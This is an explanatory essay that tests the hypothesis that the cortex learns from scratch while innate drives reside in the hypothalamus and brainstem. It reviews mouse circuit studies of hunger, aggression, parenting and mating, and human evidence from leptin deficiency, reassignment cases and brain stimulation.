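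The layout contradicts the blank slate but is consistent with Byrnes's hypothesis, because he attributes large-scale wiring to genes. The selective responses are also consistent with it, because these infants had already seen a great many faces. By three months, as Byrnes notes, an infant has been awake for about 4 million seconds. The hypothesis would be contradicted if a newborn's cortex picked out faces, to the newborn's benefit, before the newborn had seen one.

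Researchers have scanned people blind from birth while they felt 3D-printed faces with their fingers, and found a face-selective response in about the same part of the cortex as in sighted people. This is evidence against the idea that the face area's location depends on looking straight at faces. It is weaker evidence against learning from scratch, because these people had touched faces and listened to voices for years, and innate long-range connections could route that information to the usual place. The finding still contradicts the blank slate, and it suggests that the inherited wiring is quite specific.

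A face-selective response in someone who has never seen a face need not be innate. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every picture containing a face from the training images of a standard image-recognition network. The network could still tell faces apart without a significant deficit, and some of its units became selective for faces, though less so than after normal training. Features learned from other objects were apparently enough for both. This makes it more puzzling that the deprived monkeys developed so little selectivity, though a network trained on labelled photographs may be a poor model of a monkey.

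### Activity before experience

The cortex is active long before birth, and some of this activity is orderly. Tjitse van der Molen and colleagues studied it in 2025 with brain organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. An organoid has no eyes or ears, and so no sensory experience, but its neurons still fired in structured sequences. Neurons in slices of cortex from very young mice did the same. The sequences did not appear in cultures of cortical cells that the researchers had separated and regrown, so they seem to depend on how the tissue assembles itself. The team attributed them to an architecture set up during development.

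UC Santa Cruz's announcement of the work, *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* (2025), describes these firing sequences as instructions for understanding the world. That goes further than the result. A repeated order of firing could help a brain process what it later sees, but nobody has shown that these sequences carry information about anything outside the tissue. An organoid also has no behaviour that they could improve. The finding contradicts the blank slate but is compatible with learning from scratch, which allows a brain to start with any amount of structure as long as its outputs don't yet help the animal.

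Animals that have never used their eyes pose a more serious challenge to Byrnes. The commenter on his post pointed out that when experimenters never let an animal's eyelids open, its visual cortex still contains cells that respond to edges at particular angles. These cells can do something useful, detecting edges, before the animal has seen any.

Byrnes answers that learning can begin in the womb. Before the eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina, and the cortex could be learning from these as if they were images. Engineers also train networks on artificial data, so this is possible. But it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a defender could attribute almost any early ability to learning before birth. It also blurs the distinction between innate and learned knowledge. If genes shape the waves so that the cortex learns about edges, the knowledge of edges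 comes from the genes, much as the song of Byrnes's imaginary bird does.

Some features do not seem to depend on the retina. Sharma and colleagues note that the stripes of visual cortex in which cells favour one eye or the other can form in animals that have had no input from the retina since early in development. Because the stripes are part of the cortex's layout, they are evidence against the blank slate but not against the hypothesis. Edge-detecting cells would contradict the hypothesis if they still formed after researchers had blocked every source of patterned activity.

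The commenter also asked when a brain's starting state occurs, since some cells are still moving into place and forming connections while others are already responding to signals. Byrnes replied by proposing a different test, which was whether computer code that did what the cortex does, for the same reasons, could look like a learning-from-scratch algorithm. The commenter accepted that it might. Byrnes's new claim is weaker than the original, because a program that learned everything might replace the cortex even if the real cortex doesn't learn everything from scratch.

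### Genes that affect the cortex

Genetic differences between people also show up in the cortex. Chen and Macosko report that the inherited risk of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder mainly involves the principal neurons of the cortex and striatum, both part of the learning subsystem. This would be very surprising if the cortex were a blank slate.

Genes that act in the cortex can make a motive heritable even if the cortex learns from scratch and no gene describes what the person wants. A variant that slightly altered the number of cells in an area, or how fast their connections change, would alter what the area learned. Similarly, two artificial networks that start from random numbers will differ after training if one is larger or learns faster. The hypothesis that the cortex learns from scratch would be contradicted only if a gene gave a patch of cortex some particular useful content before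 any learning.

### Evolved modules

Evolutionary psychologists have long argued that genes do that. Cosmides, Tooby and Steven Pinker, a psychologist whose book *The Blank Slate* defends the idea, see the mind as a collection of specialised mechanisms, or modules, each shaped by natural selection for a problem that human ancestors faced repeatedly, such as choosing a mate or noticing cheating. Of the positions considered here, this one conflicts most directly with Byrnes's. He expects its supporters to reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, and he thinks evolutionary psychologists ask good questions within a mistaken framework.

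Their main argument is that a general-purpose learner would not know what to learn. Any situation allows countless possible conclusions, and nothing in it marks one outcome as success and another as failure. Byrnes agrees that something must define success, and says the steering subsystem does this. The cortex might then learn to spot cheats because being cheated reliably feels bad. In experiments, Cosmides found that people solve a logic puzzle much more often when it involves catching someone who takes a benefit without meeting its conditions. An innate module could explain this result, but so could the years of practice adults have had with cheats.

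Zador argued that natural selection should favour a head start on learning. This is the modular side's best reason to doubt Byrnes. The commenter made the same point about edges, which have been part of the visible world for as long as there have been eyes, so it seems odd that every infant would still have to discover them. Byrnes replied that random wiring would make a head start in the cortex impossible, but that reply relies heavily on his granule-cell argument where it is weakest.

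The two sides are closer on motives than on perception. Both accept that people evolved many specific drives, including social ones. Much of what evolutionary psychologists say about human wants could be true even if the whole cortex learns from scratch, provided the modules for these drives were in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

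## Which drives are built into the hypothalamus and brainstem?

Most evidence that some innate drives start in the hypothalamus and brainstem comes from mice, in which researchers can switch one type of cell on or off and watch what the animal does.

### How to control one type of cell

In older experiments, an electric current in a particular part of the hypothalamus made rats, cats and monkeys attack. But the current also excites nerve fibres passing through the area, so the experimenter can't be sure which cells caused the attack. The problem is worse in mice because their brains are small. According to *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression*, the area that matters most for fighting in mice is about 0.7 mm long and 0.4 mm wide.

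Optogenetics gets around the problem by targeting each type of neuron through proteins that its neighbours don't make. Researchers inject a virus carrying the gene for a light-sensitive channel, along with a genetic switch that works only in cells making the chosen protein, so only those cells build the channel into their surface. When light reaches them through a thin optical fibre, the channel opens, charged particles flow in and the cells fire, while the cells around them don't respond. Other light-sensitive proteins silence cells instead. The first group to control a rodent's behaviour this way woke sleeping mice by stimulating one type of hypothalamic neuron, according to *Controlling feeding behavior by chemical or gene-directed targeting in the brain*.

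A slower method, chemogenetics, gives the cells an artificial receptor for a drug that otherwise does little. An injection of the drug then turns the cells on or off for an hour or more. Researchers can also record the cells' natural activity by making them glow when active, or see how the animal behaves without them by making them vulnerable to a toxin.

### Hunger

The best-studied drive is hunger, and the best-studied cells are a small group in the hypothalamus that make agouti-related protein, or AgRP. These AgRP neurons become more active as an animal runs short of energy, partly because they respond to hormones such as ghrelin, which promotes hunger. *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011) reports that activating only 800 of these neurons with light made mice eat voraciously within minutes. The effect grew when the light reached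 more neurons, flashed faster or stayed on longer. The mice had no training and had never experienced the stimulation before. They ate but did not drink, so the light was not simply making them more active.

Chen, Lin and colleagues recorded AgRP neurons in mice that had gone without food overnight (*Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, 2015). When a pellet of chow appeared in the cage, the activity signal began to fall at once and was down by 37% within five minutes, with about 96% of the fall coming before the first bite. Neither a rubber stopper of similar size nor chow given to a full mouse had much effect. Peanut butter produced a larger fall than chow and had some effect even on full mice. Researchers had previously assumed that these neurons track nutrients and hormones in the blood and calm down gradually as a meal takes effect.

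These responses appeared the first time the researchers tested each mouse, but the mice already knew chow as food, so the response to chow may have been learned. Chocolate is a better test because the mice had never encountered it. Their neurons responded to it on the first presentation, and more than twice as fast on the fourth. The mice apparently had some ability to recognise an unfamiliar food, which improved with experience.

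Because AgRP neurons go quiet before a meal, their firing can't be what drives the animal to eat during it. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* attributes the eating to neuropeptide Y, one of several chemicals these neurons release. Its effect outlasts the firing, so hunger built up before the meal can keep the animal eating through it.

Researchers also disagreed about whether AgRP neurons drive eating through an unpleasant signal or a rewarding one. In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015), mice avoided having the neurons activated, which suggests that hunger is unpleasant and that animals eat to get rid of it. But *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* describes the neurons' role as rewarding.

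Both findings now seem to be right. In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) activated AgRP neurons while measuring dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. This didn't raise the average dopamine level when no food was present, but it made the dopamine response to food much larger and the response to cocaine smaller. Hunger can therefore be unpleasant in itself and still make eating more rewarding.

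The extra dopamine also affects how much the mouse eats. Bacharach and colleagues silenced the dopamine neurons for only the first five minutes after food appeared, and the mice ate less over the next half hour. Silencing them for five minutes a little later made no difference. When the researchers silenced them only as a mouse came up to the food, the mouse approached it as often as before but ate less. AgRP neurons act on these dopamine neurons indirectly, through another part of the hypothalamus, so the dopamine neurons receive inhibitory signals about half as often.

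Activating the same neurons also makes mice less anxious and more willing to take risks, as *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* notes. This resembles Byrnes's pseudocode for a starving animal, in which one bodily state changes many settings at once.

### Mice without hunger neurons

If AgRP neurons are the source of hunger, an animal that loses them should stop eating. *NPY/AgRP Neurons Are Essential for Feeding in Adult Mice* (Luquet, Perez and colleagues, 2005) tested this by giving the neurons a human receptor for diphtheria toxin, which made them far more sensitive to the toxin than ordinary mouse cells. After two injections of the toxin, adult mice were eating less than 20% of their normal amount within five days and had lost a fifth of their weight. They drank more than before, so they could still reach the tubes and lick. The researchers could keep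 them alive by putting liquid food into their stomachs.

Newborn mice given the toxin lost about 85% of the neurons, yet they grew up only about 11% lighter than other mice and ate as much, even after a fast. Five out of seven survived a second dose in adulthood, which should have starved them if the few surviving neurons had taken over the work of the rest. Luquet and colleagues concluded that a young brain can reorganise its feeding circuits in a way an adult brain can't, and that the neurons become essential at some point between 8 and 45 days after birth.

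The adult half of this result is now in doubt. In *AgRP Neurons Are Not Indispensable for Body Weight Maintenance in Adult Mice*, Cai and colleagues (2023) killed nearly all the AgRP neurons in adult mice by two different methods, and the mice still ate normally and kept their weight. They ate less than usual only when refed after a fast. Cheng Zhan, one of the researchers, explained the conflict to Fadelli (2023) in *AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus may not be essential*. Low doses of the toxin killed the neurons without affecting appetite, but high doses made even ordinary mice lose weight and sometimes killed them. The 2005 mice may therefore have stopped eating because the toxin had made them ill.

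Illness may explain part of the difference, since Luquet and colleagues also lost the occasional control mouse. But most of their control mice received the same doses and kept eating, so illness doesn't obviously explain all of it. Either way, a mouse can want food without its AgRP neurons, at least if it loses them early. Hunger must therefore have more than one source in the brain, as one would expect of a drive that animals need to survive.

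AgRP neurons matter more when food is hard to get. *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking* reports that mice that had lost most of these neurons as newborns did badly in mazes where they had to remember which cues went with food, but did well in a water maze and learned normally to fear a threat. AgRP neurons also help an animal stay warm. Mice without them can die of cold, rather than starvation, when they can eat ordinary chow for only part of the day.

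### Attack

The ventromedial hypothalamus has a similar role in fighting. In 2011 Dayu Lin and colleagues recorded its neurons in male mice. *Ventromedial Nucleus of the Hypothalamus Neurons Under the Magnifying Glass* reports that the cells fired more when another male entered the cage and more still when the resident attacked. When the visitor was female, the cells' activity fell as the encounter moved towards mating. Silencing the cells reduced attacks, while stimulating them made the males attack targets they would normally leave alone, including females, castrated males and inanimate objects.

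In 2014 Hyosang Lee and colleagues narrowed the effect to cells in this area that carry a receptor for oestrogen. *Female mouse tears contain an anti-aggression pheromone* reports that weak light stimulation made a male mount the other mouse, stronger stimulation produced a mixture of mounting and attack, and the strongest produced only attack. Calling these cells attack neurons would therefore be too simple. Light also makes a whole population of cells fire together, which may never happen naturally.

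An attack on an inanimate object shows that these cells can trigger the movements of fighting, but not that the mouse wants to fight, because a stimulated reflex can also produce a complicated movement with no goal. One way to test for motivation is to require the animal to do something unrelated to get what it supposedly wants. In 2016 Annegret Falkner, Lin and colleagues let male mice start trials themselves, with brief access to a weaker male they could attack as the reward. Some males learned the task quickly. Their ventromedial neurons became active while they were seeking access, before there was a mouse to attack. Silencing the area reduced the seeking, and stimulating it made the mice start the next trial sooner.

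Mice don't inherit the movements for operating a laboratory device, so a male that learns them in order to fight must find something about the fight rewarding. This learning is much better evidence of a motive than an attack on an object. The same reasoning supports hunger as a motive, because hungry mice will learn almost any simple task for food.

However, stimulation experiments like these don't prove that a motive is innate. The mice in the hunger and aggression studies were adults with weeks of experience with food and with other mice. Stimulating the right cells might also trigger a learned skill or desire. Showing that a drive is innate requires further evidence, such as a deprivation experiment or a circuit that develops the same way regardless of the animal's experience.

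### Care for pups

Parenting in mice provides some of the evidence for built-in drives, because males of the same age and upbringing treat pups differently depending on whether they have mated. Virgin males usually attack pups. Males that have mated stop attacking at around the time their own pups would be born, and instead groom pups and carry them back to the nest. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard linked this care to neurons in the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, that make the signalling molecule galanin.

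In 2014 Zheng Wu, Dulac and colleagues killed galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area of mice, and both males and females became much worse parents. When they stimulated these neurons in virgin males, the males stopped attacking pups and began to groom them. Virgin males with a genetic defect in the vomeronasal organ, which detects chemical signals from other animals, cared for pups even without stimulation. Virgin males therefore already have what they need to act as parents, without learning it from raising their own pups or watching another father, but chemical signals normally keep them from doing it.

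Johannes Kohl, Dulac and colleagues showed in 2018 that galanin neurons affect different parts of parenting depending on where their fibres go. Stimulating the fibres to one part of the brainstem made mice groom pups more. Stimulating the fibres to a region that contains many of the brain's dopamine neurons made mice more willing to cross a barrier to reach pups, but didn't improve their parenting once they got there. The motivation to reach pups and the ability to care for them thus depend on partly separate circuits.

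Other drives, such as hunger, can override the urge to care for young. Virgin female mice normally ignore pups or look after them. *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression* (Cao, Ammari et al., 2025) reports that about 60% of them attacked pups after a few hours without food. The aggression subsided once they could eat again, and hunger did not make them more likely to attack adult mice or prey. They did not seem to mistake the pups for food, since the sight of food quiets AgRP neurons, and these neurons became more active as a hungry female investigated a pup.

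AgRP neurons send fibres to the medial preoptic area, where neuropeptide Y from the fibres makes the neurons, including the galanin neurons, less active. When Cao and colleagues stimulated the fibres for 30 minutes before introducing a pup, all the well-fed females they tested attacked it, but 15 minutes of stimulation was not enough.

Whether hunger has this effect depends on the female's reproductive cycle, and specifically on the ratio of progesterone to oestradiol. The share of hungry females that attacked ranged from 32% at one stage of the cycle to 70% at another. To check that the preoptic area was detecting the hormones, the researchers removed its receptors for one hormone at a time:

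| Receptor removed from the medial preoptic area | Hungry females that attacked | Predicted with receptors intact |
|---|---|---|
| Oestrogen receptor | 100% | 40% |
| Progesterone receptor | 23% | 53% |

Removing either receptor had no such effect on females that had eaten, so the attack requires both hunger and the right balance of hormones. Byrnes (revised 2026), in *Two subsystems*, expects the steering subsystem to be full of such conditional rules and compares them to the code in tax software that attaches a certain form for certain states. The females seem unlikely to have learned this rule, since they had no litters of their own and nothing rewarded them for attacking.

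### Mating and company

In 2023, Daniel Bayless, Nirao Shah and colleagues at Stanford described a brain circuit dedicated to mating in male mice. Information about another mouse's scent reaches a region next to the hypothalamus, where one set of cells responds to a potential mate. These cells activate others in the preoptic area, which connect to areas that control movement and areas that handle reward. Stimulating the preoptic cells made males mate even when they had recently mated until they lost interest. The stimulation also released dopamine, and males would work to trigger it themselves.

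A mouse avoids stimulation of its AgRP neurons, which drive hunger, but seeks stimulation of its mating neurons, although both make it pursue something. The two drives therefore differ in how they feel to the animal, or at least in how they train it. Researchers could not have found this difference by watching only the eating or the mating.

The need for company is harder to study because it has no obvious bodily deficit like an empty stomach. Dulac's laboratory reported in 2025 that it works in a similar way to hunger. Mice that have spent time alone interact more than usual when they get company again, just as fasted mice overeat. The laboratory found one group of preoptic neurons that is active during isolation and another, connected group that becomes active at reunion. Manipulating these neurons changed how much contact a mouse sought. Mice also find stimulation of the isolation neurons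 unpleasant.

The mouse brain relies heavily on touch to detect company. Mice that could see, hear and smell their companions through a divider, but couldn't touch them, still behaved as though they had been alone. Touch is a simple signal that genes can specify, and it works as a proxy cue for company because a mouse that feels fur against its skin is nearly always with other mice.

Chen and Macosko list further drives, including thirst, itch, nausea and breathlessness, that researchers have produced in rodents by stimulating particular groups of cells. Researchers infer states such as "nausea" and "loneliness" from the animals' behavior. The experiments are good evidence that a mouse will avoid a certain state, but they can't show that the state feels the same to the mouse as it would to a person.

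### Animals without a cortex

An animal can evidently develop most of its species' motives without a neocortex, the six-layered part of the cortex. In 1981, Murphy, MacLean and Hamilton reported that hamsters whose neocortex was removed at birth grew up to play, hoard food, mate and raise young in the way typical of hamsters. In 1994, Jaak Panksepp and colleagues found that young rats without a cortex still invited one another to play and wrestled, though they pinned each other less often.

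These results fit Byrnes's division of the brain well, but they don't prove it. The operations spared most of the striatum and the whole cerebellum, so the animals could still learn a good deal. The animals also had the surgery at birth, when the brain can compensate well for damage, as it did in the mice that lost their AgRP neurons as newborns. Other regions might therefore have taken over a drive that normally depends on the cortex.

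In one group of hamsters, the surgeons also destroyed older cortex near the midline, including part of the hippocampus. These animals never played and were poor mothers. This is a difficulty for Byrnes's view, because he counts these areas as part of the learning subsystem. He could reply that play and mothering involve a lot of learning, and that an animal can have a drive without being able to act on it. The experiment doesn't show whether these hamsters lacked the drives or only the skills.

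Suckling is also hard to reconcile with Byrnes's view that most of the amygdala belongs to the learning subsystem, whose outputs should be useless at first. *A genetically-defined population of amygdalofugal neurons promotes suckling and early postnatal growth* found that newborn mice attach to the nipple and suck more vigorously when they need milk, so they adjust their behaviour to their needs essentially from birth. Killing certain neurons in the newborns' central amygdala made them suckle less vigorously and grow more slowly. The pups may have been learning from their earliest feeds, but they had little time to do so, and a simpler explanation is that this part of the amygdala has a function before any learning takes place.

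The brainstem also has some clear examples of built-in drives. Byrnes describes a circuit in the superior colliculus, a visual centre at the top of the brainstem, that detects a dark shape expanding in the upper part of a mouse's view and makes the mouse run. Such a shape often means that a bird is diving at the mouse, and a mouse that had to learn this from experience would usually be killed the first time. The brain therefore processes some of what the animal sees twice, in the cortex, which learns whatever patterns occur, and in the brainstem, which detects a few that mattered to the animal's ancestors.

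The earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of both the cortex and the hypothalamus, so the brain isn't an old instinctive part with a new thinking part on top. MacLean, one of the researchers in the hamster study, popularized that picture with his "triune brain" theory, which neuroscientists have since rejected. Byrnes accepts that both have early forerunners, and his own division of the brain doesn't depend on how old each part is.

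### What experience changes in the hypothalamus

The hypothalamus changes with experience, sometimes a great deal. In 2020, Stefanos Stagkourakis, David Anderson and colleagues found that as a male mouse wins fights, a connection strengthens between a region beside the amygdala and the oestrogen-receptor neurons of the ventromedial hypothalamus, which receive its signals. When they strengthened the connection artificially, fighting experience had a larger effect on behaviour, and when they weakened it, the effect shrank. About a quarter of the mice did not become more aggressive. These males had less testosterone and their connections hadn't strengthened, but after the researchers gave them testosterone, their brains and behaviour changed in the usual way.

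Winning makes a male fight more readily, but it doesn't create the goal of fighting. Chen and Macosko compare such changes to updating a variable in a program, and say that puberty and body fat also alter the strength of competing drives. A male that keeps winning is probably strong compared with the males around him, so fighting more may make sense.

A 2017 result from Ryan Remedios, Anderson and colleagues is harder to describe as a changed setting. They recorded many of the same ventromedial neurons individually and found that, in experienced males, one set of cells responded to males and a largely different set to females. The two sets overlapped in males with no adult social experience and separated gradually as the mice mated and fought. Thirty minutes of sexual experience with a female was enough to separate them, while sniffing and investigating other mice was not. The males given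 this sexual experience attacked other males the next day.

Cells outside the ventromedial hypothalamus seem to distinguish males from females first, and experience appears to sharpen the distinction once it reaches the ventromedial hypothalamus. In 2019 Bayless, Shah and colleagues studied a region next to the hypothalamus that they later identified as part of the mating circuit. In males that had never mated, its neurons already responded differently to males and females, and silencing them removed the males' preference for mating with females. A virgin male therefore doesn't seem to need a first encounter with a female to prefer females. If males had to learn to tell the sexes apart, learning would supply the trigger for both mating and fighting, and neither would pass the narrow test for an innate drive.

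## Are human drives built in the same way?

The human evidence comes mainly from people with a rare mutation, an unusual medical history or electrodes in the brain, because researchers can't switch off one type of neuron in a healthy person to see how their appetite changes. The evidence is strongest for hunger.

### Children without leptin

Leptin is a hormone that fat cells release, and its level in the blood normally reflects how much fat the body has stored. It acts on two sets of neurons in the hypothalamus. The AgRP neurons, which mice also have, promote eating. The others make pro-opiomelanocortin, or POMC, which the body cuts into smaller molecules that suppress appetite by activating a receptor called MC4R on other neurons. AgRP, the molecule that the first set releases, blocks the same receptor.

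A few children inherit two faulty copies of the leptin gene. They eat far more than other children and become severely obese at an early age. *Severe Early-Onset Obesity Due to Bioinactive Leptin Caused by a p.N103K Mutation* describes a girl of nine and her six-year-old brother whose blood contained leptin that did not work. Injections of working leptin quickly improved their eating behaviour, and they lost weight.

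The treatment also works in adults. Three members of a Turkish family lost between 47.5 and 76.2 kg in 18 months, according to *When Leptin Is Not There*. *One-year metreleptin in Colombian sisters with congenital leptin deficiency* reports that a 27-year-old woman's body mass index (BMI) fell from 59 to 38 in a year, and her 24-year-old sister's fell from 60 to 48. A healthy BMI is below 25. There was no control group for the sisters, but they probably would not have lost the weight without treatment. People with this condition had not responded to weight-loss programmes or psychotherapy, according to *Management of Childhood Obesity*.

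Leptin changes these patients' desires as well as their weight, and unlike mice, they can describe the change. They become much less preoccupied with food, and *Impaired Leptin Signalling in Obesity* adds that they feel less hungry and feel fuller both before and after meals.

Treatment also affects reproduction. The man in the Turkish family went through puberty, and the Colombian sisters began to have periods again. Without leptin, the brain apparently responds as though the body were starving, when it makes sense to look for food and put off having children.

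Leptin also affects appetite in people with normal genes. *Leptin alters energy intake and fat mass but not energy expenditure* describes an experiment in which 13 lean people fasted for 72 hours, once with leptin and once with a placebo, and then ate as much as they liked. They ate 17.3% less after leptin. The fall in leptin during a fast therefore seems to cause some of the hunger that follows, but probably not all of it. *Precision Pharmacotherapy for Childhood Obesity* explains that extra leptin doesn't help most people with obesity, because their levels are already high.

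### What one broken gene can show

The leptin gene specifies a protein of 146 amino acids, and nothing in that protein represents food or eating. People without leptin are hungrier than other people, so hunger must come from somewhere other than the leptin gene. Similarly, if the wire to a car's fuel gauge breaks and the gauge always reads empty, the driver will keep stopping for petrol. The driver's behaviour depends on the wire, but the wire doesn't contain a plan for refuelling.

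The recovery of these patients supports a stronger conclusion than their illness does. The Colombian sisters had been severely overweight since childhood and had no detectable leptin when doctors diagnosed them in their twenties. They had presumably never had the chance to learn what leptin signals, yet their appetites responded to it. This is close to a deprivation experiment, and it suggests that the connection between leptin and appetite develops without any experience of leptin, which would make one of hunger's triggers innate. The sisters might have learned the connection during their year of treatment, but the quick change in the two children makes that less likely. These cases can't show whether people have to learn which objects are food.

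Harmful mutations in the gene for MC4R are much more common. Up to 0.3% of the general population carry one, according to *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* (Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues, 2025). In one programme of exercise and counselling, children with these mutations lost weight at first but had trouble keeping it off.

Tadross and colleagues also searched the DNA of about 420,000 British volunteers for rare, damaging variants and found six genes in which such variants were associated with a different BMI, including the genes for MC4R and POMC. A drive that depends on a pathway with many parts should be vulnerable to such variants, because damage to any one part can change the drive's strength.

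### How far the human hypothalamus matches the mouse's

Mutations in the leptin pathway cause severe obesity in both mice and people, so the two species share at least the outline of this drive. To see how far the similarity extends to individual cells, Tadross and colleagues sorted 433,369 cells from the hypothalamus of 11 human donors into 452 types, 413 of them neurons, based on the genes active in each cell. They then looked for the closest match to each human neuron type among 320 types from mice.

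About two-thirds of the human cell types had a counterpart in the mouse, and 131 had none. Some of the mismatch arose because the mouse and human samples did not cover exactly the same parts of the hypothalamus. But in the middle of the hypothalamus, which both samples covered well, 30 of 91 human types had no match. This area includes the cells that control hunger and attack in mice.

Mouse AgRP neurons have a match in humans, and in both species they carry a receptor for ghrelin. Unlike the mouse cells, the human cells also make a lot of a receptor for angiotensin II, a hormone that helps control blood pressure.

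The POMC neurons differ more between mice and people. In mice, one group of them carries receptors for leptin and a separate group carries receptors for GLP-1, a gut hormone that the weight-loss drug semaglutide imitates. In people, the same POMC neurons carry both. Semaglutide reduces appetite in both species, but findings about exactly how it does so in mice may therefore not apply to people.

Genes that earlier research had linked to BMI were especially active in 291 of the 452 cell types, all of them neurons. So the genes that contribute to ordinary differences in weight seem to act partly through the brain, like the rare mutations.

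Two cells with the same active genes may still have different connections, so a match doesn't prove that they do the same job. The atlas also had too few donors to usefully compare men and women, which limits what it can show about sexual and parental drives. Given the anatomy, it is reasonable to expect that people have most of the drives researchers have found in the mouse hypothalamus, but the anatomy is weak evidence about the details of any one drive.

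### Genetic males raised as girls

The most direct human evidence about sexual attraction comes from a medical practice that doctors have largely abandoned. Between 1960 and 2000, many American doctors believed that a boy with a malformed or missing penis would be happier as a girl. Some of these boys had lost the penis in a surgical accident, and others were born with cloacal exstrophy, a rare and severe malformation of the abdomen and pelvis. Surgeons castrated them in infancy and gave them female-looking genitals, and their parents raised them as daughters.

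Neither condition involves abnormal levels of androgens, the group of hormones that includes testosterone, before birth, so the children's brains had presumably developed like those of other boys up to that point. If upbringing determined whom people are attracted to, nearly all of these children should have grown up attracted to men.

Bailey, Vasey and colleagues (2016), in *Sexual Orientation, Controversy, and Science*, found seven published cases with information about attraction:

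| Reason for reassignment | Age at reassignment | Age at follow-up | Gender identity at follow-up | Attracted to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical accident | 17 months | 32 | Male | Females |
| Surgical accident | 7 months | 26 | Female | Mainly females |
| Cloacal exstrophy | Birth | 21 | Male | Females |
| Cloacal exstrophy | Birth | 20 | Male | Females |
| Cloacal exstrophy | Birth | 11 | Male | Females |
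| Cloacal exstrophy (two people) | Birth | Not reported | Male | Females |

All seven were attracted only or mainly to females. This result is striking, but how they came to be included in the table is a bigger problem than the small sample. One doctor, William Reiner, supplied the information on all five people with cloacal exstrophy. Six of the seven had come to identify as male. Several other patients were still living as female, and none would discuss whom they were attracted to.

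*Discordant sexual identity in some genetic males with cloacal exstrophy* (Reiner and Gearhart, 2004) gives a better idea of the whole group because it covers all 16 genetic males with the condition at the researchers' clinic, aged 5 to 16. Fourteen had been reassigned as female when they were newborns. Eight of these declared themselves male during the study, while five were living as girls. All 16 had interests that the researchers considered typical of boys. But the study measured identity and interests, and a person's identity doesn't determine whom they are attracted to.

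The seven might therefore be the people for whom reassignment had failed most clearly. They might also have come to see themselves as men first and then adopted the attraction expected of men. The one who still identified as female was mainly attracted to women too, which is evidence against this second explanation.

A rough calculation shows how much the selection could matter. *Psychosexual development in genetic males assigned female* (2004) covers 29 children with cloacal exstrophy. Suppose Reiner's five cases came from this group and the other 24 all grew up attracted to men. With the two accident cases included, 7 of 31 (23%) would be attracted to women. In most Western surveys, fewer than 5% of adults are mainly attracted to their own sex. So even if the selection were this strong, upbringing alone would explain the results poorly.

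The parents also knew that their children had been born male and might have treated them differently from other girls. Bailey and colleagues reply that subtle signals from parents are unlikely to have outweighed surgery and a childhood as a girl. They conclude that male attraction to women is at least partly established before birth, but add that the cases are much weaker evidence that upbringing has no effect. Few new cases will appear, because reassignment has become rare. At one hospital, the share of genetic males with the condition who were reassigned fell from 54% in 1985–1992 to 6% in 2001–2008, according to *Updates on the Care of Cloacal Exstrophy*.

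### Hormones before birth

Androgens plausibly influence sexual attraction before birth. Some people with XY chromosomes develop atypically in the womb, in many cases because their bodies make too little androgen or can't respond to it. *Sexuality and fertility desire in a large cohort of individuals* reports that most of those who live as women are attracted to men, although attraction to women is more common in conditions that involve exposure to androgens before birth. A Y chromosome is therefore not enough to produce an attraction to women.

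Evidence from girls with XX chromosomes is less clear. Congenital adrenal hyperplasia exposes some of them to unusually high levels of androgens in the womb. *Sexual Orientation in Individuals With Congenital Adrenal Hyperplasia* reviews studies in which 40% to 100% of these girls grew up to identify as heterosexual, with a majority doing so in most studies. Androgens seem to make attraction to women more likely without guaranteeing it. The girls' exposure may have been too weak or come at the wrong time to have a stronger effect, or upbringing may have more influence in girls. The reverse experiment, in which girls with typical hormones are raised as boys, has never happened.

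Researchers have also looked for a physical difference between heterosexual and homosexual men in the preoptic area, which contains the mating neurons in mice. In 1991 Simon LeVay reported that one cluster of cells there was more than twice as large in heterosexual men as in homosexual men. William Byne later confirmed that the cluster is larger in men than in women, but he found only a weak trend toward a size difference between the two groups of men, and no difference in the number of neurons. The cluster is about the size of a grain of sand, and researchers can measure it accurately only by dissecting a brain after death. Its role in human attraction remains uncertain.

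The reassignment cases are still good evidence that upbringing doesn't set the goal of this drive in most males. But they don't show what the goal consists of before a child has learned what men and women look like.

### Emotions from an electrode

Doctors sometimes place electrodes deep in a patient's brain for medical reasons, and the patient can then describe what stimulation feels like. *Complex negative emotions induced by electrical stimulation of the human hypothalamus* (Parvizi, Veit and colleagues, 2022) reports on a patient with electrodes in 170 places. Stimulation near the ventromedial hypothalamus, where it makes mice attack, produced profound shame, sadness and fear, but no anger. The researchers confirmed that the current was the cause by varying its strength and by sometimes only pretending to stimulate.

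This result makes it risky to assume that a region that produces a behaviour in mice produces the corresponding emotion in people. The human ventromedial hypothalamus may still have a role in aggression. The patient had no rival to attack, and the current may have affected more than the intended cells, as in the older animal experiments.

It also does not show that the hypothalamus contains a ready-made feeling of shame. Single pulses of the hypothalamus produced responses in the amygdala, the hippocampus and several areas of the cortex. The hypothalamus might supply an unpleasant state that becomes shame only when the cortex adds what the person has learned about other people's opinions. The patient had also had a lifetime to learn what to be ashamed of.

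A similar case involved the midbrain, the upper part of the brainstem. In 1999 Bejjani and colleagues described a woman with a 30-year history of Parkinson's disease who was receiving deep-brain stimulation to help her move. According to Psychiatric Times, when the current reached her left substantia nigra, which contains many dopamine neurons, she became acutely depressed and had thoughts of death. The symptoms lasted less than ten minutes. So a small change in the brainstem can abruptly change how a person feels about being alive, though her thoughts of death must have drawn on concepts she had learned.

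### Compassion and status

Chen and Macosko argue that the steering subsystem also holds innate drives for compassion, social bonding and curiosity, and they list social approval among the things people innately seek. For human evidence, they cite a few stimulation cases, including the two above and one in which a patient became extremely generous.

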